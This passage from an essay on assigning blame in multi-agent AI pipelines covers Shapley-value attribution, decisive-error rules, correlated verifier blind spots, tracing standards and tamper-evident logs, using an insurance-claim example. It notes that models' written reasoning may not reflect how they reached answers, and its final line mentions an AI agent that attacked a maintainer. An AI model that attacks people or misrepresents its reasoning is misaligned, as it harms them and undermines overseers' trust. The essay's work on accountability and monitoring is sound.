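The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies efficiency and symmetry while also ensuring that an agent's blame depends only on how much correcting that agent would add to each possible group of corrections, and rises with that amount. It lacks performance monotonicity. In one of Triantafyllou and colleagues' simulations, one agent steered across a grid where some squares lowered the score. A second agent could override the first, which also lowered the score, and it acted on its own prediction of what the first would do. The second agent's Shapley blame was not lowest when its prediction was accurate, so if blame carried a penalty, that agent would have had a reason to act on an inaccurate prediction.

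The obvious alternative is to blame each agent for the loss it could have prevented by itself. This never penalises improvement, but the blame may not add up to the actual loss. On our claim, it would charge the Checker €600, the Reader €500 and the Retriever €100, twice what the insurer lost. In another simulation, where at least two of four agents had to change before anything improved, it assigned no blame at all. The Banzhaf index, which resembles the Shapley value but gives every group of other components equal weight, can also produce the wrong total. On the right-or-wrong score, it assigns 3/4 of the blame to the Checker and 1/4 to each of the other two, which adds up to 125 per cent.

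Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose a compromise called average participation. For each possible group of agents, it takes the loss that the group could have prevented, splits it equally among the members whose improvement can make a difference, and then averages over the groups. The total blame never exceeds the loss, and the method satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity. However, it leaves some of the loss unassigned. On our claim, the Checker would bear €200, the Reader about €186 and the Retriever about €129, with about €86 left over. That is a serious drawback for firms settling a bill, and I expect them to prefer the Shapley value. A company that uses blame to push its suppliers towards better work has more reason to care about monotonicity.

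Triantafyllou and colleagues studied how to divide blame when nobody knows exactly how an agent behaves. They found that calculating Shapley values from a best estimate of the behaviour typically over-blamed some agent, and more so as the uncertainty grew. They can guarantee that no agent receives more blame than full knowledge would justify, a condition they name after Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. But then agents receive too little blame in total, which weakens the incentive to behave well. They conclude that no single method is best.

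Triantafyllou and colleagues judge an agent only by results, and they discuss the standard objection to this with a car crash. One driver runs a stop sign but could have done nothing to avoid the collision. The other obeys every rule but would probably have avoided it by speeding. Judged by results, the law-abiding driver deserves more blame. The claims pipeline has the same problem, because their method compares each agent with the best it could have done given how the others behaved, not with its specification. A Reader that reported a loss of €1,100 would have cancelled the effect of the old clause. A Decider that ignored its inputs and wrote €1,000 would have saved the whole €600. Taken literally, the method blames both for not doing so. The euro figures above avoid this because they are based on each component's specified behaviour, but that brings back the arguments about what the specification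 was.

They also measure average performance, whereas an auditor usually asks about one claim. The earlier work listed this as a limitation. To address it, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) connects models of group decisions under uncertainty with the causal models that Halpern and Pearl use, and proposes a new definition of actual causation for particular events within a single run. This definition answers a different question and leaves the conflict between the four properties unresolved.

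### Rules that name a single step

Engineers debugging a system often want one place to start rather than a share of blame for each part. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems built from language models. They call an error decisive if the run would have succeeded with that action corrected, everything before it unchanged, and the later actions adjusted so that they are correct too. If several errors qualify, they name the earliest.

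In our insurance claim, the decisive error is the Reader's. If the misreading is corrected and the Retriever and the Checker then do their jobs, the insurer pays €1,000. This answer depends on correcting the later steps too. If the later components merely reacted to the corrected figure, the insurer would pay €1,100, and only the Checker's mistake would be decisive. Correcting the later steps can also make a harmless mistake count as decisive. Suppose the Reader gets the loss right but misspells the claimant's name, and then the Retriever and the Checker fail as before. Correcting the spelling and every later step makes the payment right, so by the letter of the definition the misspelling was the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues clearly do not want this, since they say that not every mistake leads to failure and relied on human annotators to pick out the serious ones.

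*Seeing the Whole Elephant* blames a verifier for missing an error it was supposed to catch. Under the job description assumed here, the decisive step is therefore the Checker's approval, at the other end of the pipeline from the Reader. If the Checker only had to confirm the subtraction, no later component was supposed to notice the misread form, and the decisive step is the Reader's misreading.

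Each rule implies a view about who may rely on whom. When Zhang and colleagues assume that every component after the first mistake would have worked correctly, they in effect hold the first component to fail responsible for what followed. The Checker can then approve any number of bad payments without being named as the component at fault, provided something upstream failed first. Under the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, upstream suppliers may rely on the Checker. That makes sense if the insurer paid for a Checker because readers and retrievers make mistakes, but it gives the Reader's supplier little reason to improve. Neither view follows from the facts of the run, and the firms could choose between them in their contracts before anything goes wrong.

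Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tries to assign blame without relying on each component's duties. The method re-runs the system from each step and identifies the latest one at which a fresh decision can still prevent the failure. If a second attempt by the Checker would sometimes catch the error, the method identifies the Checker. If it never would, the method identifies the Reader, because a fresh attempt by the Retriever still leaves a loss of €1,700. Testing one step at a time cannot divide responsibility when two mistakes cause a failure only in combination, so Shah uses Shapley values for such cases. In an artificial example with a known answer, two jointly responsible steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third received roughly zero.

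## Can a pipeline fail although every component met its specification?

The calculations for the €600 overpayment replaced a component's actual output with the output its specification called for. If every component had already met its specification, those replacements would change nothing, so every share of the blame would be zero even though the insurer had paid the wrong amount. A pipeline can fail this way because its components have adapted to one another's errors, the specifications leave something out, small permitted errors add up, or a checker has the same weaknesses as the component it checks.

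### When a repair makes the result worse

Suppose the insurer's policies cover losses before sales tax, but the Reader has always returned the invoice total, which includes tax at 20 per cent. The insurer's engineers noticed this and set the Decider to remove the tax. On a loss of €1,200 before tax, the Reader returns €1,440. The Decider reduces this to €1,200, subtracts the €200 deductible, and correctly pays €1,000. Then the Reader's supplier fixes the mistake. The Reader now returns €1,200, the Decider removes tax that is no longer there, and the claimant gets €800.

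After the update, the Reader meets its contract and the Decider follows its prompt. A purely causal test would point to the Reader, because restoring its old version would correct the payment, but deleting the Decider's instruction would work equally well. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) allows for failed runs that could be rescued by correcting any of several steps.

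*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes this kind of problem under the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When one of a model's inputs changes, the model may rely on all of them differently. A model trained on a badly calibrated input has probably learned to compensate, so correcting the input without notice can make its predictions worse. Teams also train a second model to correct the output of the first for a slightly different problem, and sometimes a third to correct the second. This can lead to an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues write from experience and do not measure how often this happens.

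*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of repairs in a system that writes captions for photographs. The system's Visual Detector lists words for what a photograph seems to show, drawn from a 1,000-word vocabulary, and gives each a score. A Language Model turns the list into 500 likely captions without access to the photograph. A Caption Reranker then compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

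Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to correct each component's output by hand, because building a better component to test whether it helps would be expensive. Workers added or removed objects and activities in the Detector's list, flagged ungrammatical or implausible captions, and chose the best of the Reranker's top ten. The researchers then ran the later components on the corrected output and asked workers to rate the final caption. They did this for 1,000 photographs and counted a caption as satisfactory if most workers gave it at least 4 out of 5.

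| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Visual Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Visual Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Visual Detector, all corrections | 68.0% |
| Language Model | 59.3% |
| Caption Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities alone gave slightly worse results than correcting nothing. Nushi and colleagues explain that the Language Model often could not form a sensible sentence with the corrected verbs, and wrote things like "A woman holding an office". But the drop was seven photographs in a thousand, which could easily be noise in the ratings.

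One individual case is more convincing. The Detector wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers corrected the list, the Language Model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead, so the caption was worse than before the correction.

The system's designers had expected improvements to the Detector to help most, but the Reranker mattered more. Even a perfect Reranker could help only with the 80.8 per cent of photographs for which the top ten included a satisfactory caption. The three repairs gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points separately, a total of 27.5, and 29.1 points together. The gains in this system were therefore nearly additive on average, although interactions in opposite directions may have cancelled out. "Changing Anything Changes Everything" seems to be more a warning about particular cases than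 a description of what usually happens.

The teddy bear example shows that correcting one component may not fix the system. Anyone who calculates a component's share of blame from what its repair would have achieved therefore has to run the rest of the pipeline with that component corrected. The example is not a clean case of failure without a fault, however, because the Detector did make mistakes.

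### When the specification or the hand-over is wrong

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks safety engineers have concentrated too much on faulty parts. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) says the most common accident models assume that component failures cause accidents and that more reliable components would prevent them. She argues that this assumption held for fairly simple electromechanical systems but no longer holds for complex systems that combine software, people and organisations.

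Her alternative starts from constraints that the system must always respect. As *System safety engineering* (2014) explains, the analyst then asks which processes, inside and outside the system, keep it within those constraints. An accident means this control was inadequate, which can happen even when every part is working. One constraint on the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost during its landing attempt in 1999, was that it must not hit the surface with more than a certain force.

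Engineers knew that the lander's touchdown sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. But the software requirements did not mention it, according to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a summary of another of Leveson's papers. The most likely explanation for the loss is that the software mistook the signal for a landing and shut down the engines too early. If so, the lander was lost even though the sensors behaved as expected and the software met its requirements.

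The insurer's old policy clause is a similar case. No payment may rely on a clause that is no longer in force, but no component's contract included enforcing that rule, so testing each component against its own contract would have found nothing wrong. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that checking each component of an AI system cannot replace checking the whole.

The best-known figures on how systems of several language models fail come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which covers seven popular frameworks for building such systems. Six experts identified 14 types of failure, in three groups, by working from 150 traces rather than a fixed list, a method social scientists call grounded theory. The experts' agreement on labels was 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. A language model then labelled 1,642 traces, and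 its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

| Group | Approximate share of labelled failures | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | For example, agents repeat steps or lose the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | For example, a conversation restarts and loses its progress |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checks are missing, incomplete or wrong |

An earlier version of the paper gave 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 per cent, and some later work, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), still quotes those figures.

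The first row includes agents that disobeyed their task or their role, which are ordinary component faults, so it does not measure the proportion of failures in which every component met its specification. Cemri and colleagues' attempts at repair provide better evidence. Changing only the system's design, while keeping the same underlying model, improved results by up to 15.6 per cent, so at least some of the failures came from how the developers had arranged the parts.

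In a forecasting pipeline from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later stages settled on a confident probability without checking whether the evidence passed to them had any substance. This failure is easy to overlook when an interface specifies the format of a conclusion but does not require any support for it.

The shares might also be very different for a pipeline with several owners. The systems Cemri and colleagues studied have a common workspace and coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that act for different parties and keep private information. Three of Cemri and colleagues' failure types, including repeated steps and lost history, do not arise in that setting, and some other types arise only there.

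### When small permitted errors add up

A contract for a machine-learning component can hardly require it never to make a mistake, so it is more likely to set an acceptable error rate. Suppose each of $n$ components is right with probability $p$, their errors are independent, and any error spoils the result. The whole chain is then right with probability

$$P=p^n.$$

| Each component is right | 3 components | 20 components | 50 components |
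|---|---|---|---|
| 98% of the time | 94.1% | 66.8% | 36.4% |
| 99% of the time | 97.0% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% of the time | 99.7% | 98.0% | 95.1% |

If the Reader, the Retriever and the Decider each achieve the 98 per cent accuracy their contracts require, together they get 5.9 per cent of claims wrong before the claims reach the Checker. For each of those claims, some component produced a wrong output, and a good trace may show which. But its supplier can reply that the contract allows two such errors in every hundred claims.

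Small errors that each component's contract allows can add up to a failure. Suppose the contracts allow the Reader, a currency converter and the Decider to be off by €5 each, but the insurer allows no payment to be off by more than €10. If each is €4 too high, the payment is €12 too high even though every component met its contract. If each €4 error were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, all three would go in the same direction only a quarter of the time, and otherwise two would cancel. But if all three components rounded up, their €4 errors would break the insurer's rule every time.

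The captioning system in *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) failed in this way when a caption mentioned a blender that was not in the photograph. The Detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the Language Model had built a rather implausible sentence around it, and the Reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. The researchers concluded that they could not separate the three contributions, and added that such combinations of smaller, hidden errors are not uncommon.

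The formula can overestimate the failure rate, because some errors never reach the output and others may coincide. If the insurer's three components all went wrong on the same difficult 2 per cent of claims, only 2 per cent of the results would be wrong, rather than 5.9 per cent. Shared weaknesses are much more harmful when one component is supposed to catch the others' mistakes.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

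On 100,000 claims, the three components would produce about 5,880 wrong payments. A Checker that misses one wrong payment in ten lets 588 through. A second checker, equally good and independent of the first, would reduce that to 59. But if both checkers always miss the same 5 per cent of wrong payments, and their errors on the rest are independent, about 310 get through, even though each checker still misses only one in ten overall. Adding more checkers that miss the same 5 per cent cannot bring the figure below 294.

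*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) generalizes this. Each wrong output has its own probability $\alpha$ of passing a check. If $k$ checks have the same $\alpha$ for each wrong output but are otherwise independent, the proportion of wrong outputs that pass all of them is the average of $\alpha^k$. Extra checks quickly remove errors with a low $\alpha$ but remove almost none of those with an $\alpha$ close to 1.

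In the claims pipeline, the Reader and the Checker might both use the same image-reading model. A claimant writes a 2 that looks like a 7, so the Reader reports €1,700 instead of €1,200. The Checker compares the payment with the form, as it should, and also reads €1,700. Both components may be well within their promised error rates.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In public results for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs agreed about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In results for 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of which had more options, pairs agreed 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture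 agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed.

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since accurate models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. But shared mistakes still cause serious problems when one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

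Newer measurements are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of whether an AI agent's work met a list of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding tasks. This is compatible with the findings of Kim and colleagues, who measured how often models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It also doesn't prove that the judges err independently. Two independent judges that each err on 20 per cent of items would share about 11 per cent of their combined errors, so the measured overlaps could still be higher than chance would produce.

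There is little evidence that a checker finds more errors because it is a different model from the one that wrote the work, although using a different model seems sensible. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by one model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7 per cent. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

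Planted errors are also an imperfect test of a checker. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* points out that a checker can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the ones that the component it checks tends to make. An insurer testing its Checker should therefore use real mistakes made by the Reader and the Decider.

Even an independent checker can catch a smaller share of errors when the component it checks improves. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) varied the worker while keeping the checker fixed, and found that stronger workers made subtler errors, which the checker was more likely to miss. Replacing the Decider with a better model could therefore reduce the number of wrong payments but make the Checker less able to catch those that remain. Sculley and colleagues describe a related problem with systems that combine several models' answers.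 Improving one model can make the combined answer worse if its remaining errors are more like those of the others.

Some remedies make shared errors rarer but do not eliminate them. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) has a model translate a programming task into two different formal languages, so that two wrong translations are less likely to be wrong in the same way. The rate at which wrong pairs agreed fell from 25.23 to 21.88 per cent on one set of tasks and from 10.07 to 5.72 per cent on another.

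### Is there a culprit one level up?

One could reply that someone was still at fault in these cases, even though no component was. The insurer accepted the Reader's update without testing it together with the Decider. It connected three components without working out their combined error rate, and it bought a Checker built on the same model as the Reader. The people who wrote the lander's software requirements did not mention the false signal.

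This reply is largely right about accountability. A forum can question an integrator about how it chose and connected the parts, even if every part met its specification. The Mars Polar Lander is probably the strongest example, because the relevant fact was already known and only had to be included in the requirements.

But after any failure, we can write a specification that would have prevented it, so saying that the specification was wrong tells us little about blame unless someone could reasonably have known better at the time. If nobody could have, there may be no culprit at any level, as with the Decider's rare mistake in subtraction. The captioning system's designers knew its parts well and still misjudged which one was most worth repairing. But the full set of simulated repairs cost only $1,850, so an integrator that could have run a similar test and chose not to has a weak excuse.

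Shared models are harder to foresee because a supplier may not disclose which model its product uses. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had publicly stated a connection. The insurer could still have compared the Reader and the Checker on claims whose correct amounts it knew. Kim and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for anyone who uses one model to judge another.

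An investigator who moves the blame up a level also has to look beyond the trace, for example to find out who approved the Reader's update and what its supplier had disclosed. Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that the most effective accident models "go beyond assigning blame" and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including organisational ones. An investigator who stops at the insurer's failure to test the update may never ask why the supplier could change the Reader without warning its customers.

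## What must be recorded, and how can the records be trusted?

To find out whether the supplier changed the Reader between two claims, an investigator needs a record of which version handled each one. A log of the components' outputs would not include the version or show whether the Decider received the wrong deductible or made it up.

### A trace, field by field

A trace has one entry for each step of a run. The entries for two of the steps behind the €1,600 payment might look like this:

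| Field | Retriever | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Claim 4817, run 1 | Claim 4817, run 1 |
| Step identifier | 2 | 3 |
| Parent step | 0, the claims program | 0, the claims program |
| Component version | Retriever 2.3 | Decider, instructions of 4 May |
| Model requested | None | General model |
| Model that answered | None | General model, June version |
| Full input | Request for the deductible on this policy | Instructions, loss of €1,700, old clause |
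| Output | Old clause | Payment of €1,600 |
| Tool calls | Search of the policy library | None |
| Retrieved documents | Old clause (score 0.91), current clause (score 0.89) | None |
| Sampling settings | None | Temperature 0.2, seed 100 |
| Time | 10:14:02 | 10:14:05 |

The run identifier connects the entries for one claim, and the step identifiers put them in order. The parent step is whatever called the component. In both cases, that was the insurer's own claims program.

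Unlike the Retriever's output, the list of retrieved documents shows that the current clause was in the library and that the Retriever gave the old one a slightly higher score. The Decider's input contains the €100 deductible, so the Decider did not invent it. Investigators also need the Decider's instructions. In the earlier tax example, an investigator who saw the loss of €1,200 and the payment of €800, but not the instruction to remove tax, would probably conclude that the Decider could not subtract.

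OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, publishes standard names for most of these fields. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has one field for the model requested, such as gpt-4, and another for the exact model that answers, such as gpt-4-0613. It warns that the provider named in a record may not be the actual provider, because some platforms pass requests on to other companies' models.

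The sampling settings are recorded because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The temperature controls how random the choice is, and the seed is a number the software uses to generate the random choices. But OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result", so recording the seed does not guarantee that a re-run will match the original run.

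Under the same conventions, the record of a retrieved document should include at least an identifier and a relevance score. If the policy department later edited the old clause but kept its identifier, the identifier would no longer lead to the text the system retrieved. The insurer therefore needs to keep the retrieved text or a dated copy of the library.

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) gives some evidence that the source files are worth having. It describes a system built at Amazon that diagnoses ag failures caused by errors in prompts, knowledge bases, tool descriptions or written procedures. On synthetic failures, one part of the system had to decide whether to add missing content or correct existing content. It chose correctly 83 per cent of the time when it could open the source files and 33 per cent of the time when it could not.

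### What happens when fields are missing

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* tested how much the inputs and other details matter. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a coordinator with a fixed set of specialists, and SWE-Agent is a single agent that uses tools to repair software. The researchers copied every request and response without altering the systems by placing a program between each system and its language model.

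Three people experienced in debugging such systems then labelled the responsible component and the decisive step in each failure. Agreement between their independent labels was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

The researchers gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the traces and the correct answers or test results, and asked it to name the component and the step at fault. They repeated this without the inputs, without the metadata, and without both. The metadata included the task, each agent's instructions and tools, and the system's design and code.

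| What GPT-4o received | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 62% | 28% |
| No metadata | 55% | 21% |
| No inputs | 54% | 18% |
| Neither | 51% | 16% |

Another method let the model open individual steps as needed. Without full traces, its accuracy fell from 66 to 54 per cent in identifying the component at fault and from 30 to 17 per cent in identifying the step. The paper reports that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76 per cent, which is the relative gain from 17 to 30 per cent.

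Inputs consist largely of earlier outputs, but they also show which messages each component could see and what instructions it had. A list of outputs gives only the order in which the components acted. Even with the full trace, GPT-4o named the wrong step in about seven cases out of ten, so missing fields are only part of the difficulty.

The same researchers also examined 184 failures from the earlier benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, whose logs contain only outputs. They judge that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of these failures from the logs. In one example, the cause became much clearer after they re-ran the system to recover the inputs. They do not explain how they reached the 21 per cent figure, so it is best read as an expert estimate.

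### Following a claim from firm to firm

Even if every supplier keeps good records, someone has to join them up. Engineers solved a similar problem for large websites, where one click can involve dozens of services. They used a technique called distributed tracing. When one service calls another, it passes on the run identifier and its own step identifier. The second service records both in its entry, so an investigator can later assemble the entries from all the services into a tree. OpenTelemetry calls each entry a span. In the example from OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the top span covers an agent's whole task, and the spans below it cover each call to a model or a tool.

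The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a standard format for passing these identifiers. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry's conventions extend the format to the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting models to tools. It also reports that not every product built on the protocol follows the conventions yet. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, warns that one layer that doesn't comply "breaks the whole chain". If the contractor's Retriever drops the identifiers, for example, the insurer and the contractor may be unable to match their entries with each other's.

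Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, compared tools advertised as producing OpenTelemetry records. Some convert the standard fields into their own format, and one records numbers as text. If the field names don't match, a monitoring screen can show zeros without an error message. He advises inspecting the raw records before trusting a claim of compatibility. The standard is also unfinished. Wang reports that OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository still had no official release on 21 August.

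The default settings are probably a bigger problem for attribution. OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts, tool arguments, retrieved documents and outputs unless the user asks for them, because they can contain sensitive data. A default trace of the €1,600 payment would list the components, the models, how long each step took and how many tokens (the word fragments that models process) each model handled. It would not include the €1,700 loss or the old clause. An insurer that turns on full recording only after a dispute begins will not have those details for the disputed claim.

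### From calls to data

A tree of calls also doesn't show where the data in the payment came from. The claims program called all four components, so they sit side by side in the tree, even though the Decider used results from the Reader and the Retriever. PROV, a W3C standard for provenance records, provides a way to record these relationships between data and processes.

PROV calls a piece of data an entity and a process an activity. An agent is the person or software responsible for an activity. The Decider's calculation "used" the loss of €1,700 and the old clause, and it "generated" the payment. The Retriever's search used the policy library and generated the clause. An investigator can follow these links back from the payment to the claim form and the library.

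*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard to AI agents. It defines an AI agent as one kind of PROV agent and adds separate records for tool executions, model calls, and the prompts and responses. A single graph can then connect the agent's work with ordinary programs and data. Programmers capture the records by adding a short marker to each tool and sending model calls through a wrapper.

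The researchers demonstrated this on a workflow for printing metal parts in layers, modelled on one under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. A physics model predicts the effects of different settings for the next layer, other software scores the options, and a language model chooses one. Each choice influences the next, so one mistake can affect many later layers. The researchers used five example queries to show how to trace a decision back to its prompt and the original sensor data, or forward to everything it affected.

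Forward tracing may be more valuable to the insurer, because it could find every other payment that used the old clause so that those can be corrected too. Tracing backward leaves more work to do, because it returns everything upstream of the payment, including components that worked correctly, and someone must notice a wrong result before starting the search. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and did not measure whether the graph helps people find faults more quickly or accurately. Their software also records only a name and an identifier for each agent, although the model can hold details such as the versions of its tools.

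### Detecting changes to a log

A supplier that may have to pay for a failure has a reason to alter its records. So does the insurer, which may hold the only complete trace. A tamper-evident log lets others detect a changed entry, though it doesn't prevent the change.

Most such logs rely on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short code of fixed length. With a modern function such as SHA-256, even a tiny change to the data produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on that entry and on the previous code:

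$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $r_i$ is entry $i$ and $h_i$ is its code.

We can work through a toy version by hand. Starting from 0, we multiply the previous code by 7, add the new entry's amount, divide by 997 and keep the remainder as the new code. Suppose somebody later changes the Reader's entry from €1,700 to €1,200.

| Entry | Original amount | Original code | Amount after the edit | Recalculated code |
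|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 1,700 | 703 | 1,200 | 203 |
| Retriever | 100 | 36 | 100 | 524 |
| Decider | 1,600 | 855 | 1,600 | 283 |

If the culprit changes only the amount, an auditor who recalculates the first code gets 203 but finds 703 in the log. A more careful culprit would replace all three codes to make the log consistent again. The auditor can then detect the edit only if she has a copy of the original final code, 855, stored where the culprit cannot reach it. That copy would also reveal the deletion of the Decider's entry, because the chain would end with 36 instead of 855. The insurer should therefore send its latest code to an outsider regularly.

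The toy rule is easy to cheat. Changing the Reader's amount to €2,697 would leave every code unchanged. Real hash functions are designed to make such a substitute impractical to find.

Checking one old entry in a long chain is slow, because the auditor has to recalculate every code from that entry to the next one she trusts. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. For the four entries in our claim, the insurer calculates a code for each entry, combines the Reader's code with the Retriever's and the Decider's with the Checker's, and then combines the two results into a single root code. To prove that the Reader's entry is in the log, the insurer gives the auditor that entry, the Retriever's code, and the combined code for the Decider and the Checker. The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with the copy she already has.

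The number of codes needed for such a proof grows very slowly with the size of the log, so a log of about a million entries requires only 20. The insurer can also prove that one entry is in the log without disclosing the contents of the others, which helps when they contain another customer's data or another supplier's secrets. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees in this way and also to prove that a newer version of a log still contains everything in an older one.

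### Receipts between suppliers

Suppose the insurer's log lists the Reader's output as €1,700 and the supplier's log lists it as €1,200. Both logs may have valid hash chains, since a firm can start a chain with a false entry. Digital signatures help settle such disputes. A firm signs a message with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The Reader's supplier could sign each result together with the claim number, the version of the Reader and a hash of the form it received. The insurer would sign a receipt in return. The supplier could not then plausibly deny reporting €1,700, and the insurer could not attribute a different figure to it. The hash would also prevent a dispute over which scan the insurer sent.

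*PeerReview*, a 2007 paper by Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel, builds on these ideas to expose faulty machines in a network with no trusted central authority. Each machine keeps a hash chain of the messages it sends and receives. Every message carries a signed copy of the sender's latest hash, so a machine that shows different logs to different partners leaves signed evidence that it did so. Other machines act as witnesses by running a correct copy of the program on the inputs recorded in the log and comparing the results with the recorded outputs. A mismatch proves that the machine is faulty, and any third party can check the proof.

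The system has two main guarantees, which hold if messages eventually arrive, nobody can forge signatures, and every machine has at least one correct witness. If a machine's fault affects a correct machine, the correct machines will eventually expose or permanently suspect the culprit or one of its accomplices. No one can produce valid proof against a machine that behaved correctly, although others may suspect it temporarily if it replies slowly.

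These guarantees appeal to suppliers who don't trust one another, but they would not have helped much with the misread form. In *PeerReview*, a machine is faulty only if it departs from its program. If the Reader's model misreads a 2 as a 7, a witness running the same model on the same scan will also get a 7, and the machine will pass. The method could catch a supplier that secretly ran a different program or altered the result before sending it.

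The witnesses also need a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Language models accessed over the internet may not do this, even with a fixed seed. The Decider's provider is also unlikely to give a copy of its model to the insurer's other suppliers.

### What a trustworthy log can leave out

Hash chains and signatures show that an entry hasn't changed since someone committed to it, but not that it was true when written or that the log includes every step. If a clerk at the insurer corrects a figure by hand and the claims program doesn't log the correction, the chain can still pass verification. Receipts reduce this problem where two firms exchange messages, because each has evidence of what the other received. They don't help with a step inside one firm, or when both firms agree to leave something out.

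A model's explanation of its own answer also calls for caution. The diagnostic system of Zhao and colleagues relies on statements in an agent's written reasoning, such as a claim that it followed a certain procedure, to identify the source that misled the agent. An authentic log proves that the model wrote the statement, but the model may have reached its answer in some other way. Wang also notes that records of an agent's steps do not reveal the model's private reasoning.

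Full records also take up a lot of storage, especially when a system resends the whole conversation with each call to a model. The Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant averaged about 29 calls. If every call added 1,000 tokens, the conversation would end at 29,000 tokens, but a log that stored the whole conversation at every call would contain 435,000. Storing each message once and referring to it by its hash avoids most of the repetition. Many firms keep traces for only a fraction of runs. A sample is enough to find out why a service is slow, but a claimant who asks about one payment needs the trace of that payment.

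Privacy is a harder problem because the most useful fields are often the most sensitive. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* used public tasks and a browser with no personal history, filtered out possible personal identifiers, and inspected each trace by hand before release. An insurer's traces, however, contain the injuries, addresses and bank details of real claimants. Wang recommends that firms decide what to filter, how long to keep it and who may see it before turning on full recording.

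The insurer could keep the sensitive text in a separate store and put only its hash in the shared log. It could then delete the text when the retention period ends without breaking the chain. But a hash of a short or predictable item, such as an amount in euros, is easy to reverse by trying every likely value. Adding a long random number to the item before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

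The same arrangement can protect trade secrets. The contractor could put a hash of the Retriever's ranking rules in the shared log and, if a dispute arises, reveal the rules only to an independent expert. The expert could then confirm that the rules match the hash. However, the contractor would have to agree to this in advance, and a dominant model provider could refuse. Even a law that requires firms to keep logs may not require a supplier to show them to the insurer.

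### Who is behind an identifier?

A name in a trace is useful to a forum only if it leads to a person or firm. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for an agent's identifier, name and description, but the application itself supplies the name and description. The OpenClaw agent that attacked a maintainer had a name, but its operator was hard to find.

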